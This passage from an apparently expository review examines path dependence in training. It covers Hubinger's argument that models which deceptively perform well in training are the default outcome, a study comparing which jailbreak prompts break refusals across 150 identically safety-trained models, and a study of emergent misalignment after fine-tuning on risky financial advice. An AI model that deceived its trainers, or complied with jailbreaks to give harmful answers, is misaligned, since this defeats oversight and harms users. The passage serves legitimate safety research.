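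When path dependence is low, the outcome depends on which solution is simplest and quickest to run. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well in training, so a deceptive model's goal can be very simple, while an aligned model has to represent what people want. But the aligned model is quicker to run, because a deceptive one has to do extra computation to work out how to behave.

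Hubinger concludes that deception is the default outcome. Both are arguments about future systems, not measurements, and assume training so demanding that a model must fully understand the intended goal to succeed.

Hubinger cites the BERT results and the large differences between reinforcement learning runs as evidence for high dependence. Hubinger's evidence for low dependence is grokking, where networks eventually arrive at the exact answer, and work by Mingard and colleagues. They found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would find it by drawing random weights and keeping those that perform well. Hubinger leans slightly towards low dependence. However, the grokking evidence mainly shows that runs agree on the answers, and the clock and pizza networks give the same answers by methods that differ at least in their details.

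Path dependence also combines properties that might not occur together. In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader described a small network trained with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then without it. This network settled on a different boundary between its two classes than a network trained without the penalty throughout, and kept that boundary for at least 5,000 steps. A recipe could therefore give nearly the same result from every seed even if a brief early change would easily alter that result, and experiments that vary only the seed would not detect this sensitivity.

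### Refusals and misalignment across runs

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Chang and colleagues used language models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order in each run, which produced 150 models.

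Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different seed | 0.811 |
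| Neither the pretraining run nor its data | 0.779 |

Which prompts worked therefore depended much more on the pretraining seed than on the dataset used after pretraining. Results on 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify a model's pretraining run from all 75 about 98% of the time.

The data had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse than on which prompts it failed on. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in the failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. The pretraining run still mattered enough that comparing two datasets using one model each ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

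Chang and colleagues tested which aspects of a seed matter by repeating one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. The models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. This agrees with the image classifier results in the previous section, where a tiny change at the start had almost as much effect as a new seed.

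In this case, the results differ between the two kinds of consistency that Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish. The pattern of refusals changes very little with the order of safety training, but noticeably more across pretraining runs. That fits fairly high path dependence, although a correlation of 0.811 is still substantial, partly because some prompts work on almost every model and others on almost none. With only three seeds per dataset, the experiment cannot show whether runs form separate groups, and none of the models has more than a billion parameters.

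Evidence on a different kind of failure suggests the opposite. Models fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code, sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a solution that learned the narrow task without this side effect. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push training towards other minima.

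They then looked for runs that had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers than another run. The largest advantage in alignment was small and shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so it was probably mostly sampling noise. In general, the better a model had learned the financial advice, the more misaligned its other answers were.

This suggests low path dependence, but only for one narrow form of fine-tuning, and the experiment varied the schedule rather than the seed. Zhang and colleagues add that the runs may have reached different minima that all produce misaligned answers. If so, the runs would count as several outcomes in a theory of weights but could count as one in a theory of alignment.
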